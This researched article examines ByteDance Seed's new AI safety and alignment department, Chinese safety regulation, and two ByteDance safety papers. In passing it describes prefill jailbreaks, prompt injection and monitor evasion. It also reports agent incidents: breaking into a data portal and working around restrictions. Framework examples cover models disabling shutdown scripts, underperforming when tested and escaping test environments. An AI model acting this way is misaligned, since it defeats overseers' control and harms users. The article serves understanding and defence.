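# ByteDance Seed's alignment department and frontier safety work at other Chinese AI developers

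## The claim that ByteDance was first, and how to test it

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video apps TikTok and Douyin, develops its AI models in Seed, a research lab that dates from 2023. Seed builds the models behind the chatbot Doubao. Zheng's *字节Seed单设安全部门*, an analysis on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, cites QuestMobile figures showing that Doubao had 382 million active users in June 2026.

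On 13 October 2026 The Paper, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, reported that Seed had announced a new department, "Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness", in an internal email. The department's work is to keep models within what people intend and permit, and to guard against the severe harm that more capable models might make possible. The newspaper said Seed was the first frontier AI lab in China to set up a separate department for safety and alignment. A frontier lab is an organisation that trains general-purpose models near the limit of current ability. Other Chinese organisations that could be called frontier labs include Zhipu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent, Alibaba and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory.

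If ByteDance was first, none of the other Chinese AI developers had a separate department for safety and alignment before the autumn of 2026, by which time their models were in use around the world.

### Where the claim came from

The news site DoNews relayed The Paper's report on the afternoon it appeared, in an item by Yang (2026), *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险*. The item reports that Chinese model teams had until then mostly kept safety and alignment work inside the company-wide compliance system, meaning the staff and procedures that ensure products meet legal and content rules. In the same sentence, it introduces the claim about Seed with "it is understood" (据了解), a phrase Chinese reporters use for information whose source they do not name. A reader could not tell whether the claim came from the email, a ByteDance spokesperson or the reporter's own knowledge of the industry.

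A day later, Securities Times's *字节跳动设立大模型安全与对齐部门 聚焦Agent安全与前沿风险* carried both halves of the sentence almost unchanged, but opened it with "according to the company". The claim is therefore most likely ByteDance's description of itself. The rest of the coverage is consistent with this, since the outlets described the department's purpose in nearly identical words, even though several wrote that their own reporters had "learned" the news. ByteDance may have given the same text to several newsrooms, though a widely leaked email would also explain the shared wording.

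ByteDance may still be right that it was first, but it has an interest in the claim, and none of the reports that repeated it compares Seed with another Chinese lab by name. Securities Times interviewed an outsider, Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, who took the reorganisation as a sign that leading developers were starting to make safety an independent function. Wang was explaining what the change meant and did not review what other developers had done before.

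The claim lost its qualifications as other outlets repeated it. At 11:56 on 13 October, the technology site IT Home published *国内首家，字节Seed设立单独的大模型安全与对齐部门* (2026), which credits Sina Tech but opens its headline with "first in China" and drops "it is understood". Five minutes later, DoNews published *字节跳动Seed成立国内首个AI安全与对齐部门* (2026), a short item that an AI model wrote, according to its disclaimer. Its headline calls the unit China's first AI safety and alignment department, without limiting the claim to frontier labs. The item also presents the department as a response to recent incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, which IT Home had listed only as background. In English, Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) repeated the claim and credited it to The Paper.

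Other newsrooms reported the department but left the claim out. Lü (2026), in *字节跳动Seed单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门*, published by Yicai Global's Chinese-language sister outlet, gave only the department's name, reporting line and purpose. A slightly longer Beijing Business Today item, which the financial portal Eastmoney reposted as *字节跳动Seed设立大模型安全与对齐部门* (2026), also omitted the claim. The omission in TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) is the most telling, because TechNode linked to The Paper's article and so presumably had access to the sentence. Short news items leave out many details, so these omissions don't amount to denials, but the claim had fewer independent backers than one might assume from the number of headlines.

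Reuters reported the claim most carefully. Its story, published by AsiaOne as *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026), attributes "first" to The Paper, which it describes as state-backed. Reuters itself only calls the announcement "a rare public disclosure" by a major Chinese developer of a dedicated effort on frontier-model safety. That claim is weaker and easier to defend because it concerns only what companies have announced, not what they have done.

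### What each word lets in

Much of the disagreement over the claim would be about whether "first" means first to create such a department or first to announce one. Press archives and company documents can settle who announced one first. They can also refute the claim that ByteDance created the first, by revealing an earlier department, but they can never fully confirm it. Chinese developers seldom publish their organisation charts, so a rival could have run a similar unit for a year without any newspaper knowing.

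"Separate department" is a loose term, since a department at ByteDance can be a working group inside a lab. TechNode reported that in an earlier reorganisation, Seed's foundation-model team created four "first-level departments", including one for pretraining data and one for the chat products. If any named group with safety as its job counts, then Seed already had one, the Responsible AI team whose members are now moving into the new department, and small teams at other labs count as well. A stricter test might require a unit outside the chain of command of the people who build the models. Seed's department would fail that test, because its head, Yan Lin, reports to the head of Seed, Wu Yonghui.

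The definition of "frontier lab" determines which developers ByteDance must be compared with. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, counts if the term covers any organization that does research on large models, but not if it covers only companies whose models are widely used. If it counts, a single earlier safety department there would disprove the claim. The word "lab" is also hard to apply consistently across companies. Seed is one part of a very large company, so a department of Seed is different from a department of ByteDance as a whole. Moonshot and DeepSeek do little besides build models, so a company safety team at either one is also a lab safety team.

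"In China" could refer to where a company originated or to where its staff work. ByteDance qualifies in the first sense. The second is less clear, because Seed has labs in China, Singapore and the United States, as Yicai Global noted, and the ten research jobs it advertised for the new team are in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. Part of the department may therefore be in the United States.

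### Safety, security and two meanings of alignment

The remaining phrase, "safety and alignment", is even harder to interpret in translation. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, meaning that a system does no harm, and security, meaning that outsiders cannot break into it or steal from it. English has separate words for these. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, in the Chinese AI newsletter ChinAI, keeps both meanings by translating *anquan* as "Safety/Security".

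In August 2026, ByteDance reportedly formed another unit with *anquan* in its name, on the same level as Seed and Douyin. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) calls it an "AI data and safety" department, while Cheng's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* calls it an "AI data and security unit". According to TechNode, its work includes finding, generating and cleaning training data and checking the data's quality. A reader relying only on the English word "safety" could wrongly conclude that ByteDance had a top-level AI safety department two months before the one that made the news. The same mistake is possible with every other Chinese developer that has an *anquan* team, since many such teams work on network defence, data protection or banned content.

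In October, ByteDance used "alignment" to mean making a model's behaviour match human intentions and safety limits. Chinese labs have often used the word for the standard training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. ByteDance's *Top Seed Talent Program*, an older, undated recruitment page, lists the tasks of an "Alignment team" as instruction tuning, reward models and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback. In instruction tuning, engineers train the model on example requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the assistant is then trained to score well on those predictions. With AI feedback, another model compares the answers instead.

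Developers use these techniques for safety, to make a model refuse dangerous requests, but also to make it polite, helpful and good at following a format. If alignment means this kind of training, every company with a chatbot, including ByteDance, has had people doing it for years, so no company could have been the first in October 2026. *字节跳动单独设立大模型安全部门 把控智能体风险* (2026), a report in the business magazine Caixin, explains alignment as getting AI to follow people's true intentions and act safely, and adds that in a product such as Doubao this shows in the compliance of the output and in the quality of answers, including on values. In China, compliance includes following the state's rules on content, so a team that does "alignment" may spend much of its time on what a chatbot is allowed to say.

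"Preparedness" is the newer and more specific half of the department's name, and the part that most distinguishes the department from an ordinary training team or a compliance office. Zheng explains it as getting ready for risks that may appear as models grow more capable. OpenAI used the word earlier, setting up a Preparedness team in 2023 and then publishing a Preparedness Framework, which lists the dangerous abilities the company tracks in its models and the safeguards it requires before release. ByteDance's choice of the same term suggests that it had this kind of work in mind.

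### What to ask of every developer

The relevant work concerns frontier risk, which is severe harm that only the most capable models make possible. The usual examples are expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, major cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, observed that China had begun to talk more concretely about such catastrophic risks while investing heavily in AI.

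Agents have made some of these risks less hypothetical. An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, running code or operating other systems. Seed2.1, released in June 2026, can handle files, call tools, write code and set up the environment the code runs in. When an agent goes wrong, it may delete a file or send the wrong message rather than just give a bad answer. Zheng points out that a malicious instruction in a web page, document or email can divert an agent from its task, and that the more permissions the agent has, the more damage this can do. IT Home recalled that two weeks before ByteDance's announcement, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents might have tried to get round safeguards on their own, and had notified more than 100 outside organisations.

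How a developer releases a model affects what it can do about such problems afterwards. ByteDance offers Seed2.1 through Doubao, its coding tool TRAE and a paid programming interface, all of which it can restrict or switch off. Many other Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They cannot recall these models, so their last chance to take precautions is before publication. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes widespread global adoption of such models.

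Outsiders learn about safety work mainly from system cards and third-party evaluations. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. The developer can draw on access that outsiders lack, but it also decides what the report includes. A third-party evaluation avoids that problem because another organisation does the testing, though its value depends on what the tester looked for. One such tester in China is CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, which invites companies to register for the assessments that ChinAI covers.

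With these terms in hand, one can put the same four questions to ByteDance and to every other developer, whatever names their teams carry:

1. Who does the frontier risk work? It may be a team with its own head and staff, a few researchers inside a training group, or compliance officers who mostly handle content.

2. To whom do they report? A team under the head of model development sits close to the models and the computing power, but its superior also has to get products out. A team under the compliance chief is free of that pressure and may see a model only when it is nearly finished.

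3. What do they test, and what do they publish? A test of whether a chatbot avoids forbidden political topics reveals nothing about whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Published methods and scores count for more than a statement that tests took place.

4. Can they delay or limit a release? Zheng found no public information on whether ByteDance's new department takes part in release reviews, or may demand further tests or suspend a feature, and argued that the department's real weight depends on this. Zheng's point of comparison was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which a model that reaches a set level of ability requires stronger safeguards. A written rule of that kind would be good evidence, and so would a case in which a developer actually held a model back.

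Many of the answers will be missing because Chinese developers disclose little about their internal arrangements. A company that publishes nothing about frontier risk may be doing nothing, or it may be working on it privately. This uncertainty counts against any confident claim to be first, including ByteDance's.

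## ByteDance Seed's Alignment and Preparedness department

Yan Lin runs the new department, which does ByteDance's frontier risk work, and reports to Wu Yonghui. ByteDance staffed it with existing employees. According to DoNews's account of the internal email, the Responsible AI team and some members of the Chat team are moving into it. ByteDance has not published the department's size, and Zheng noted that it had not explained how many people came from each team or how they would divide the work.

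The Responsible AI team was an obvious choice, but the transfer from Chat is harder to interpret. A report from three weeks earlier may help explain it. On 23 September, DoNews relayed a report by the Chinese business outlet LatePost that Seed's post-training team for chat was shrinking because the business needed less of its work. This team uses Seed's base models to train the smaller models that Doubao uses directly. Some of its staff had already moved to other groups. If this is the "Chat team" in the email, the department gained people who know how to change the behaviour of Doubao's models, but they came from a team that was already shrinking. DoNews did not link the team's shrinkage to the transfer.

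ByteDance disputed part of LatePost's story. Ifeng's *“豆包宇宙”大爆发，chat还是焦点吗？* (2026) quotes Liu Xing, who runs public relations for Doubao, as denying that the company had cut Doubao's chat staff in half. Liu said the change affected 11 people, three of whom left the company, in a product team of fewer than 50. Liu did not directly address the changes in post-training, the part of the story that might bear on the new department.

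The sources also disagree on what to call the unit. Chinese outlets give its name as "Seed Model-Alignment&Preparedness" and call it a *bumen* (部门), or department. TechNode also calls it a department, Yicai Global uses both "department" and "unit", and the Reuters story on AsiaOne uses "team". ByteDance Seed's careers page calls it the "Seed Alignment & Preparedness Team". The hyphen in the longer name may mean that "Alignment & Preparedness" is one branch of a group called "Seed Model", but this is only a guess based on another Seed team, "Product Posttrain-Chat", where the words before the hyphen name the larger group. Yan reports directly to Wu, whatever the unit's formal rank.

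### Five areas of work

According to the summary in Caijing's *字节跳动 Seed 单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门* (2026), the email gives the department five areas of work: model specification, safety evaluation, alignment training, protective systems and risk monitoring. ByteDance has not given examples of each, but the terms have fairly settled meanings among AI developers.

A model specification is a written account of how a model should behave. For example, if a user asks an agent to free up space on a computer, the specification would state whether the agent may delete old files on its own or must ask first. Without one, engineers have no agreed standard for judging whether the agent did something wrong.

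Safety evaluation measures how a model behaves and what people could use it to do if they wanted to cause harm. Testers might hide an instruction in a web page telling an AI agent to forward the user's emails to a stranger, then count how often the agent obeys. For CBRN risks, which the email explicitly mentions, biologists might judge whether a model's answers would give real help to someone trying to grow a dangerous pathogen.

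Alignment training changes the model itself. For example, engineers could place an agent in thousands of simulated tasks where the quickest solution is to use a password without permission, and reward it for stopping to ask. The training works if the agent also stops to ask in situations the simulations did not include.

Protective systems work outside the model to catch problems that training missed. For example, a filter might check each command an agent is about to run and block any that would send customer records outside the company. Risk monitoring begins once people are using the product. Staff or another model might search usage records for a group of accounts that each ask an innocent-looking question about the same toxin.

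Zheng places specification and training in the development stage, describes evaluation as testing the limits of a model's abilities, and places protection and monitoring after release. A department that does all five could work on a model from development until after its release. Zheng suggests that ByteDance may have wanted to shorten the path between testing, training and release. The email also promises open cooperation with outside research institutions and third-party evaluators, but the reports don't name any.

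### The recruitment drive

The day after The Paper's story, Seed advertised the ten research jobs on its WeChat account. According to Reuters, Seed promised the new team computing capacity and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams.

The promise of "comparable" computing power could matter more than the number of jobs. To train an agent by trial and error, researchers must run the model through a task many times, which takes a lot of computing power if the model is large. A safety team with few chips has to experiment on small models and hope that the results carry over to large ones. But the promise is vague. "Comparable" could mean that each safety researcher gets as much computing power as each model developer, or that the whole department gets as much as a whole development team, which would be a far larger commitment. In its English job advertisement, ByteDance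 promises only "substantial compute resources".

The advertisement is the most detailed public account of what the department intends to do. It focuses mostly on agents, which researchers are to train to check whether they have authorisation, recognise risks and stop when necessary, while keeping enough autonomy to be useful. ByteDance wants the training to reduce deception, unauthorised actions and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task its trainers intended. The researchers must also check that safe behaviour extends to new tasks and survives further training. Developers usually keep training a model after its safety training, and each new round can weaken the safe behaviour it learned.

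For frontier risks, the recruits will work with specialists to evaluate dangerous capabilities in areas such as CBRN and cybersecurity, and will build safeguards. They will also automate red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Their programs will generate jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads). The successful attacks will become training examples.

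ByteDance wants to detect risks by monitoring records of an agent's actions, its written reasoning and its internal representations, which are the patterns of numbers inside the model as it works. It also wants to measure how well these monitors work, what they cost and how easily a model could evade them. The plan to measure evasion implies that ByteDance is at least considering that its own model might try to avoid detection.

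The preferred qualifications include experience with AI control, which aims to prevent a model from causing harm even if training has not made it trustworthy, and with scalable oversight, which helps people supervise work too complex for them to check directly. Researchers developed both fields largely out of concern about loss of control. The advertisement does not mention Chinese content rules. Its preferred qualifications are more specific to safety research than those in *Research Scientist*, an older, undated ByteDance advertisement for the predecessor team. The older list includes influential projects or papers in machine learning and success in programming contests.

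ByteDance offers a base salary of $254,400 to $588,000 a year for the American post, before bonuses and shares. Ten new researchers is a small number for Seed. In February, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Building Out Artificial Intelligence Team in US* (2026) counted nearly 100 open Seed jobs in the United States alone, where the lab was also looking for people to improve its text, image and video tools. This comparison understates the department's size because the ten will join existing staff.

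### The earlier team and its research

The Chinese technology site Jiqizhixin dates the Responsible AI team to 2021. If so, the team is older than Seed and must have begun elsewhere in ByteDance. By the time of the *Research Scientist* advertisement, it was part of Seed and was called "Seed Responsible AI".

Seed's Global Data team also worked on safety. Another undated advertisement, ByteDance's *Model Safety Analyst*, describes a post there. The analyst would design safety evaluations, study the results and use them to inform the next version of a model. ByteDance would consider graduates in law, journalism or international relations as well as computer science, which suggests the evaluations dealt at least partly with the content of answers. The reports of the October email do not mention these analysts, so some of Seed's safety testing may remain outside the new department.

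Two papers show what ByteDance's safety researchers worked on before the reorganisation. Neither names the Responsible AI team in its author affiliations, but Xiaojun Xu worked on both. The first came from ByteDance Research in San Jose, one of the three cities where the department is now hiring.

#### Making a model forget

*Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) looks for a cheap way to remove bad behaviour from a trained model, and examines how far a developer can get using only examples of bad answers. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, needs examples of good answers, which are expensive because people often have to write them. Bad answers are easier to find because users report them and testers can produce them automatically.

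Their method runs ordinary training in reverse. In normal training, engineers show a model some text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the text becomes more likely. Yao and colleagues adjusted the parameters so that harmful answers became less likely. The technique is called gradient ascent. On its own it damages a model badly, so they combined it with two other terms. Each training step follows this rule:

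θ(new) = θ(old) − ε₁∇L(forget) − ε₂∇L(random) − ε₃∇L(normal)

θ is the model's parameters, each L is a quantity that training is meant to reduce, ∇L is the direction in which that quantity rises fastest, and the ε values set how much each term counts. L(forget) falls as harmful answers become less likely. L(random) falls as the model becomes more likely to answer a harmful question with unrelated text. L(normal) measures how far the model's predictions on harmless questions have drifted from the original model's, so reducing it protects the model's ordinary abilities.

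The researchers found that the standard measure of progress was misleading. By this measure, the model appeared to have forgotten the harmful answers after about 200 batches of training, but it kept producing them until about 1,000 batches. By then, a model trained with gradient ascent alone was also giving nonsense answers to harmless questions, which is why the third term matters.

Yao and colleagues tested the method on three openly available models, using 200 harmful questions that were not used in training. The largest model, Meta's Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 51.5% of them before unlearning and 3% after unlearning with all three terms. They also trained the models on the first Harry Potter book and then used unlearning to remove it. Llama 2 reproduced recognisable text from the book in 81% of extraction attempts before unlearning and 1% afterwards.

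The drawback was that the models mostly answered harmful questions with blank space or gibberish. The researchers accepted this because a model trained only on bad answers cannot learn what a good one looks like. They also showed that a developer could train the model to give a fixed refusal instead.

Their boldest claim is that unlearning achieved better alignment than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in about 2% of the computing time. On the smallest model, 7.5% of answers to unseen harmful questions were still harmful after full RLHF, compared with 7% after the three-term unlearning method and 3% after the version without random answers. But that last version produced almost no meaningful text in reply to harmful questions, while RLHF produced varied and readable answers. The claim therefore holds only if alignment means just avoiding harmful output.

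The paper's list of uses covers harmful answers, copyright, false statements, users' privacy and compliance with content policies that change often, such as TikTok's community guidelines. The list does not include biological weapons or loss of control, which suggests that the priorities at the time were the everyday concerns of a company that runs large platforms.

#### Stopping a harmful answer midway

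By 2025 the research dealt more directly with deliberate attacks. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) studied a weakness in how developers train models to refuse. Most models learn to refuse in the first few words of an answer, so if an attacker can write the opening for the model, it often carries on from there. On one standard set of harmful requests, an opening of 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) cut the refusal rate of several models from nearly 100% to below 10%. Training models to refuse later in an answer helped, but with a 500-token opening, models trained that way refused only about 40% of the time.

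The solution uses a short marker that chatbot software inserts before a model answers, to show that the user's message has ended and the assistant's turn has begun. Because models learn to refuse immediately after this marker, they come to associate it with judging whether a request is harmful. Zhang and colleagues found that inserting the marker again in the middle of a harmful answer often caused the model to break off and refuse.

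They turned this into two defences. The simpler one requires no training. The system pauses at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy of the conversation. It inserts the marker into the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the answer and shows the refusal instead. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the answer.

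The second defence reads the model's internal state directly. The system inserts the marker and passes the numbers the model computes at that point to a linear probe, a small classifier that computes little more than a weighted sum. The probe labels the answer harmful or harmless. The researchers trained it on ordinary and harmful conversations, and it correctly classified more than 99.5% of conversations held back from training.

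With a 500-token harmful opening, Google's Gemma 2 refused at most 1.3% of requests with no defence, between 79% and 94% with the simpler defence, and at least 99.7% with the probe, depending on the set of requests. The probe cut the average success rate of four common jailbreak techniques against Gemma from more than 50% to 2%. It blocked at most 1.8% of harmless answers on each of seven ordinary benchmarks, and each check took about 25 milliseconds. After the researchers retrained Gemma on harmful material, the refusal rate with the probe was still about 90%.

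Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a few harmful words may appear before the system stops an answer. They also acknowledge that the probe needs access to the model's internal state, and that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can remove it. The probe therefore suits developers that keep their models on their own servers, as ByteDance does with Seed2.1. The researchers suggest that the same check could run just before an agent acts, which would make it directly useful for the department's main task.

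Both papers describe real technical work and support the view that ByteDance had capable safety researchers long before October 2026, but they reveal little about Doubao's safety. Yao and colleagues tested models from Meta, and Zhang and colleagues tested models from Meta, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither paper includes a Seed model in its main experiments or states that ByteDance uses the method in its products.

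### Why ByteDance made the change

ByteDance's stated reason is as much commercial as protective. According to DoNews, Seed's leaders concluded that safety and alignment would determine whether models could be used on a large scale. Zheng explains that people who will happily let a model write a paragraph may not let it handle their files or enter a company's internal systems, and that business customers want clear limits on its permissions, a record of what it did and a procedure for when something goes wrong. A lab that wants to sell agents for valuable work has to offer these things.

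Doubao's reach makes any agent that ByteDance adds to the app more consequential, though Zheng cautions that active Doubao users don't necessarily use its agents. Chinese regulators' May 2026 rules on agents also overlap with the department's duties, but Zheng doubts that regulation alone explains the reorganisation.

The other reason was a run of incidents abroad. DoNews's account of The Paper's story refers to frequent cyberattacks and similar events after agents escaped their limits. It names no companies, but the best-known cases of 2026 involved American developers. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent broke into an Australian health insurance data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September, according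 to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 9 October, four days before The Paper's story, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

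These cases closely match the behaviour described in ByteDance's advertisement, which includes teaching agents to stop when they lack authorisation. The cases probably influenced the timing of the announcement, or at least its wording, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a company needs time to plan a new department and Seed's agents had been on the market since at least June. DoNews's account mentions no incident involving ByteDance's own agents.

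### Power over releases

ByteDance has not disclosed whether the department has any say in the decision to release a model, which is not among its five areas of work. Zheng argues that a separate department has a stable head and a clear reporting line, but that its influence on the pace of releases depends on procedures, resources and the power to act on what it finds. Zheng wants ByteDance to explain which models and products the evaluations cover, how third-party tests fit into the release process, and what happens when a test reveals a dangerous ability.

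According to the job advertisement, researchers who assess frontier risks will provide evidence "to guide development and deployment decisions". The department's findings are therefore meant to reach the people who decide on a release. But the findings are only advice, which somebody else can overrule. The advertisement does not identify that person or set a level of risk at which a release must wait.

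The most likely person is Wu Yonghui, or someone above Wu. This kind of arrangement can work because Yan can take a worrying result straight to the head of the lab, who has the authority to hold a model back. Seed's view that safety decides whether models can spread also gives Wu a business reason to listen. But Wu is also responsible for making Seed's models competitive, and is under considerable pressure to do so. Huxiu's *字节跳动组织调整* (2026), an article from 2 December, reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, expects Seed to catch up with the best models in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. A written rule would help when a late but promising model does badly on a safety test.

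There has been little opportunity to see how the arrangement works. According to Huxiu, Seed's last major update to its base model was Seed2.1, in June, so the department has not yet faced a large release. By early December, the department appears to have published no paper, evaluation or safety policy under its own name, and ByteDance had not publicly named anyone hired for the ten posts. Seven weeks is a short time to recruit senior researchers and publish their work. Seed itself was changing quickly in those weeks. Leiphone's *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？* (2026) describes a lab that was spending heavily on recruits and regrouping its teams, while Huxiu reports that several important staff members had left during the second half of the year.

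The introduction to ByteDance Seed's earlier *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) lists evaluations of basic language and vision abilities, performance as an agent, and efficiency, but not safety. The model could already search the web, write and run code, and operate software by looking at the screen, and Seed tested how well it did these things on dozens of benchmarks. For example, it scored 69.0 on an internal test of customer support, ahead of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in the comparison. If the department has gained real influence, the card for Seed's next major model should report safety results, such as how often the agent exceeds its permissions and how much help it gives with biological or cyber attacks.

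## Chinese government rules and industry safety pledges

Chinese law requires ByteDance to assess its chatbot Doubao, but mainly for what the chatbot might say. The central regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. The measures apply to companies that use AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to that public, so they don't cover a powerful system that a lab trains and uses only internally.

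A company whose service could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the government. *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024 by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, compares the procedure to licensing. The assessment covers content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. Companies registered 238 chatbots, image generators and similar systems in 2024, bringing the total to 302.

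The measures forbid output that incites people to overthrow the state, damages national unity, promotes terrorism or spreads pornography, among other things. In February 2024, a government standards committee known as TC260 turned these duties into a test. Its document lists 31 risks, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and leaks of business secrets. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions about these risks. Its staff must put at least 1,000 of them to the model and find at least 90% of the answers acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions put to it from a second bank, which contains questions it should not answer. The company uses a third bank to check that the model doesn't refuse too many harmless questions.

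TC260 also told companies to watch for AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and for the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons. But it left these dangers off the list of 31, so a model could pass without anyone testing for them.

Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content with both a notice that people can see or hear and hidden information in the file. Labels help people recognise a fake video, but they have little bearing on frontier risk.

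The newest duties come from implementation opinions on agents, which the CAC and other departments issued in May 2026. According to Zheng's summary, users have a right to know what an agent decides on its own and to make the final decision, and the agent may not go beyond what they have authorised. For example, an agent asked to compare train tickets should not buy one with a saved bank card. The opinions also call for "behaviour fences" (fixed limits on what an agent can do), attack detection, permission controls, supply-chain checks and third-party evaluation.

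These provisions are more closely related to frontier risk than the content rules are, since an agent that exceeds its authorisation is a small-scale loss of control. But implementation opinions are policy guidance, which binds companies less firmly than a regulation does.

### How safety work came under compliance

These rules help explain why, according to The Paper, most Chinese model teams kept safety work inside the compliance system. Lawyers prepare the registration, people who know the content rules write and mark the test questions, and product staff add the labels. The work must be ready by a product's launch, and the company offering the service is responsible for mistakes. A company such as ByteDance already had many people doing similar work for its video apps, so it was natural to make the same part of the organisation responsible for chatbots.

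This arrangement affects which risks get attention. A compliance officer has good reason to check whether a chatbot gives a forbidden answer about Chinese politics, because the regulator will ask, but much less reason to test whether the underlying model can plan a cyberattack. The officer may also lack the skills and computing power to run that test.

However, there is little direct evidence for the word "most". DoNews's account of The Paper's story names no companies and gives no count, and no survey of Chinese developers appears to have tested the statement. ByteDance fits the statement only partly, because the Responsible AI team and the safety analysts in the Global Data team both worked inside Seed before October 2026. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests also has to be done close to the people who train it, whatever the company's formal structure. The statement is therefore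 probably right about registration, content review and monitoring, but more doubtful about safety training.

Specialists close to the government have acknowledged gaps in the usual procedures. The research academy CAICT wrote in *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026) that traditional management mechanisms were poorly suited to AI safety. In China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre listed ordinary compliance tests that companies still needed to carry out routinely, covering contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards.

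### AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

Chinese officials have nonetheless described the more extreme risks in increasing detail. On 14 September 2026, a month before The Paper's story about ByteDance, TC260 released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, following versions in 2024 and 2025. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drafted the new version under the CAC's guidance with research institutes, government bodies and companies.

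TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists "behaviour that departs from expectations" among the risks that come from models themselves. To complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass safeguards. It may also deceive the people evaluating it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

TC260 illustrates the risk with three kinds of incident, which it attributes to industry reports. After a user ordered a shutdown, some models changed or disabled the shutdown script so they could continue working. Others detected that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better result. Others broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores.

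The second kind of incident is a particular problem for regulators because a model that can recognise a test and behave differently in it may get a good result only because it detected the test. TC260 warns that such behaviour threatens the validity of safety evaluations and people's ability to control and interrupt a model. The same problem would affect the question banks used for registration, though the incentive for a chatbot to hide its abilities is weaker there than in a test that might delay its release.

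The framework calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI "always" remains under human control. The preface warns that, in the longer term, self-improving models may develop faster than people can predict or manage, or in unforeseen directions. TC260 also wants research towards shared international rules on catastrophic risks.

Most of this concern predates version 3.0. China Daily reported that the 2025 version introduced the principle of preventing loss of control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also found growing Chinese concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The clearest change in 2026 is the attention to agents, which now have their own risk category and an appendix on managing them. A new section on cyberattacks includes the possibility that an agent with a legitimate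 task might attack another system without anyone telling it to.

The framework also shows how broad the term *anquan* can be. TC260 lists foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software among the safety risks. It also warns that bad training data can disturb a model's "value alignment" and lead it to produce illegal information, which ties alignment to content control. It calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" but treats preventing risk as the purpose of governance, so a company could cite the framework to support either a cautious or a quick release.

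TC260 notes that users can remove or weaken the safeguards on open-weight models, and that a developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because their makers design the safety rules alone and outsiders find the models hard to audit. This criticism applies to ByteDance, which keeps Seed2.1 on its own servers.

The framework is guidance that companies are not legally required to follow, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview that Hangzhou's news site reposted. Wen added that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when supervising companies, and that following it may win customers' trust. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, told China National Radio that evaluation should combine companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

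### Obeying the rules without testing for dangerous capabilities

SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, has argued that a Chinese lab can meet every rule without testing its models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The rules largely support this argument. Registration tests what a public service says, labelling identifies its output, and the opinions on agents deal with permissions. The most relevant warnings are in a voluntary framework.

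*China's Mythos Moment*, published in the ChinaTalk newsletter in July 2026, discusses how Beijing would respond to a Chinese model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In it, a ChinaTalk analyst observed that the government did not seem to monitor releases for cyber or biological capabilities. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had both apparently come out without close scrutiny.

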